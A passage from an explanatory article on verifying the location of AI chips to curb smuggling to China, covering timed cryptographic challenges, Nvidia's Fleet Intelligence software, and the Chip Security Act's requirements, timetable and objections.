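1. The server picks a long random number, called the challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it. Only a holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it.
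3. The chip sends the signature back, and the server stops the clock when it arrives.
4. The server verifies the signature with the public key on file for that serial number.
5. The server converts the time into a greatest possible distance.

If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal, the chip can be no further away than

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2.

The formula divides by two because the signal has to go out and come back. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a signal through fibre would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back.

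The 10 milliseconds also include the time the chip took to sign, delays in network equipment and any detours in the cable. All of these make the chip look further away than it is. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, could reply in little more than 3 milliseconds over a direct cable. If it takes 10, the reply shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore.

The owner of a chip can delay its reply but can't speed it up, because the chip has to receive the random number before it can sign it. A smuggler might put a computer in Singapore to answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. That computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which takes at least 26 milliseconds.

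Microwave links and lasers between satellites carry signals at close to 300,000 km a second, faster than ordinary fibre, so a cautious checker would use that speed rather than fibre's.

| Time until the reply reaches Singapore | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Does it rule out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | 600 km | Yes |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
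| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal went through ordinary fibre |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

A chip in Kuala Lumpur may take 30 milliseconds to reply because the network is congested, so a reply that slow does not show that the chip is in Shenzhen. The server can repeat the request when the network is less busy. Because delays can only add time, one fast reply is enough to rule out Shenzhen, however many slow replies came before it.

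The method needs landmark servers in the right places. A server in Singapore works well for checking chips in Malaysia because both are far from China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, even if the signal went through fibre. The chip might take longer than that to sign the number. For a data centre in northern Vietnam, officials would probably have to put a landmark server inside the building or send an inspector.

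### What a missing reply means

Some chips will fail the check even though they are where they should be, and a small error rate could create a lot of work. Suppose officials check 100,000 chips a month and, to use an invented error rate, one correctly located chip in 1,000 fails even after several attempts. That would produce about 100 false alarms a month, or 1,200 a year. Visiting each of those chips would take about two-thirds as many checks as the 1,840 that BIS completed for goods of all kinds in fiscal year 2025. The burden might be lighter, because a broken connection would make every chip in a building fail at once, and one telephone call could explain hundreds of failures. The real error rate would depend on the networks and on how many times the server repeats the check.

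A chip that is switched off, in a box or on an isolated network can't reply to a location check. If Megaspeed's missing chips were in a Malaysian warehouse, they would have failed every check for an innocent reason. The owner could clear up the doubt by connecting a sample that the inspector picks at random. A smuggler who had sent the chips to China could not do that, and could not substitute replicas of the kind allegedly used in the Supermicro case, because they don't contain a key.

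A server's failure to answer a location check is useful evidence only if there is a deadline for answering. If Supermicro's contracts had required each server to reply within, say, 60 days of delivery, the company would have noticed thousands of missing replies without anyone visiting a warehouse. The check would have achieved little if the buyer could keep saying that the machines were still in boxes.

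Two other limits are harder to fix with a deadline. If someone copies a chip's key, a computer in Singapore can sign for a chip in Shenzhen and pass the test. The damage is small if each chip has its own key and thieves have to extract the keys one at a time, but much larger if they steal a whole batch from the manufacturer's records. Location checks also can't show who is using a chip, because a rented server stays where it is when the customer changes, as TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out.

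A failed location check does not stop a smuggled chip from working, so its main value is in preventing the next shipment. CNAS argues that location checks would show which devices had been smuggled and which exporters and later buyers were responsible.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a program that reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the data covers power use, temperature, memory traffic, how busy each chip is and where it is operating. The software can't switch a chip off, which Jacobs explains as a way to head off fears that Nvidia had built in a remote kill switch.

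Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the location estimate uses data from the chips and measurements of network delay. This is the same principle as the timed signal, but it isn't clear whether Nvidia's version gives a strict upper limit on distance or a best estimate. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the software works on three generations of chips: Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, Blackwell, and Vera Rubin. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but apparently not on Hopper, it can also use cryptography to confirm that the components are genuine and properly configured.

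The software was optional at first, and Jacobs concluded that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling. Nvidia has since made it compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that computing providers in South-East Asia had to enrol to become official Cloud Partners, which get preferred access to chips. Elsewhere the software was still voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

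On 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang met House members in private, Nvidia went further and announced that all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, the purpose is to provide location information for US government audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

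The announcement left out much of what an outsider would need to judge the system. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain exactly how it would determine a chip's location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. An obvious penalty would be to stop selling to the company, but Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia hardware for months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed.

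Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. TradingCenter points out that nobody can calculate the percentage covered without knowing how many chips should be. The figure is smaller than the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone is known to have imported, so coverage is probably low. Customers install an open-source program, so outside experts can inspect what it collects, but this doesn't tell them how accurate the resulting locations are.

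Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from the system. A buyer in Shenzhen has no reason to install the software, and a front company could install it only on the few machines it had kept. Nvidia would have to compare the serial numbers of the chips that report with those of all the chips sold to that customer, directly or through server makers, and ask about any that don't report.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

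The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of check. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The Senate version, as published by the U.S. Congress, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export. The bill has since become more flexible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

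The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding to the House defence bill that June requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. Commerce could choose among these:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that every chip is accounted for
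- timed signals to a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce thinks gives significant confidence

Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. The June text does not guarantee that every chip leaving the United States will be tagged, although Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, summarised it that way. Commerce could rely entirely on inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, which would give a dishonest buyer time to prepare. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the Supermicro allegations support the point.

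The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would escape it until they next change country or owner. It would cover only chips for AI data centres, and not those inside the United States. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, but would not have to. Such a record would amount to the registry CNAS had in mind.

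The duty to report failed checks also became weaker between March and June. In the March version, as quoted by Rehman, the final regulations must require companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. In Huizenga's June text, the regulations "may include" this duty. Without it, a company could collect thousands of failed checks and BIS might never see them.

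The June text also sets a slow timetable. The dates below assume that the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Deadline | Date | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Must report to Congress on the methods it plans to use |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Must propose regulations |
| 1 year | 31 December 2027 | Must issue the final rule and require a mechanism |
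| 2 years | 31 December 2028 | Must report on stronger mechanisms |
| 2 years after that assessment | About the end of 2030 | May require the stronger mechanisms |

Commerce could act before these deadlines. If it took the full year and smuggling continued at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate, chips equal to about 480,000 H100s would reach China before the first checks began. BIS could move faster by making regular proof of location a condition of export licences, as CNAS suggested in 2025. Most sales of advanced chips to non-American companies in Malaysia and its neighbours now need a licence, so BIS could try this there without waiting for Congress.

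The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would give BIS enough extra work for ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It also puts the cost to companies that don't need export licences below $214 million a year, but that figure covers only giving information to Commerce on request. The office leaves out the cost of the mechanisms themselves, because exporters of these chips already need licences and have no right to receive one. The estimate therefore gives little indication of what Nvidia or its customers would pay to track chips.

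### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account appears in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put the statement in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

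Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account alone wouldn't settle the matter. But Nvidia had announced its own location software three months before the association's letter, which makes "infeasible" hard to defend for newer chips with a working connection. A better objection is that location checking is untested. Software that helps willing customers find their own chips may not catch an owner who is trying to deceive it, and the error rate across millions of chips could be very different from the rate in a trial.

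The second objection is about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips, including those of American allies. The risk depends on the design. A chip that only signs a random number reveals very little, while a program that sends detailed operating data from many companies to one cloud service gives attackers a more attractive target. Huizenga's June text instructs Commerce to prioritize reducing such risks when it considers stronger mechanisms. It also states that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a limit on where a chip will work, or physical changes to the hardware for location checks.

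Foreign customers may still distrust chips with location checks required by the American government. China raised this concern in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20 and mentioned American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Losing Chinese customers would cost Nvidia less now than it would have then, because the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia matter more, and some of them may share the concern. For such cases, Huizenga's text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

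Supporters reply that location checks could increase sales. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, argues that the United States could send more chips to partly trusted countries if it could verify that they stayed there. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would recommend export rules that could be relaxed for chips with these mechanisms. This would benefit an honest Malaysian company that now has to wait for a licence, if Commerce follows its own recommendations.

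### The annual defence bill

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for about half a century, so sponsors often try to attach other measures to it. By July 2026 the Senate's version was due to include the Chip Security Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report published by Senator Banks's office. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported, while the Senate's was stalled.

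The Nvidia scandal gave the Act new momentum. On the day Huang returned as chief executive, Cotton called on Congress to pass it, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen of Reuters. On 3 December, shortly before Huang's public hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include it in the final defence bill. People familiar with the matter told Eastland of Bloomberg that his was the last approval needed and that negotiators had made only minimal changes to the Act. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had neither released the final text nor voted on it.

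Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check on that licence before the chip could connect. The check might make smuggled chips much less useful, rather than only showing that they were missing. It would also be much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia and its customers have tried to avoid.
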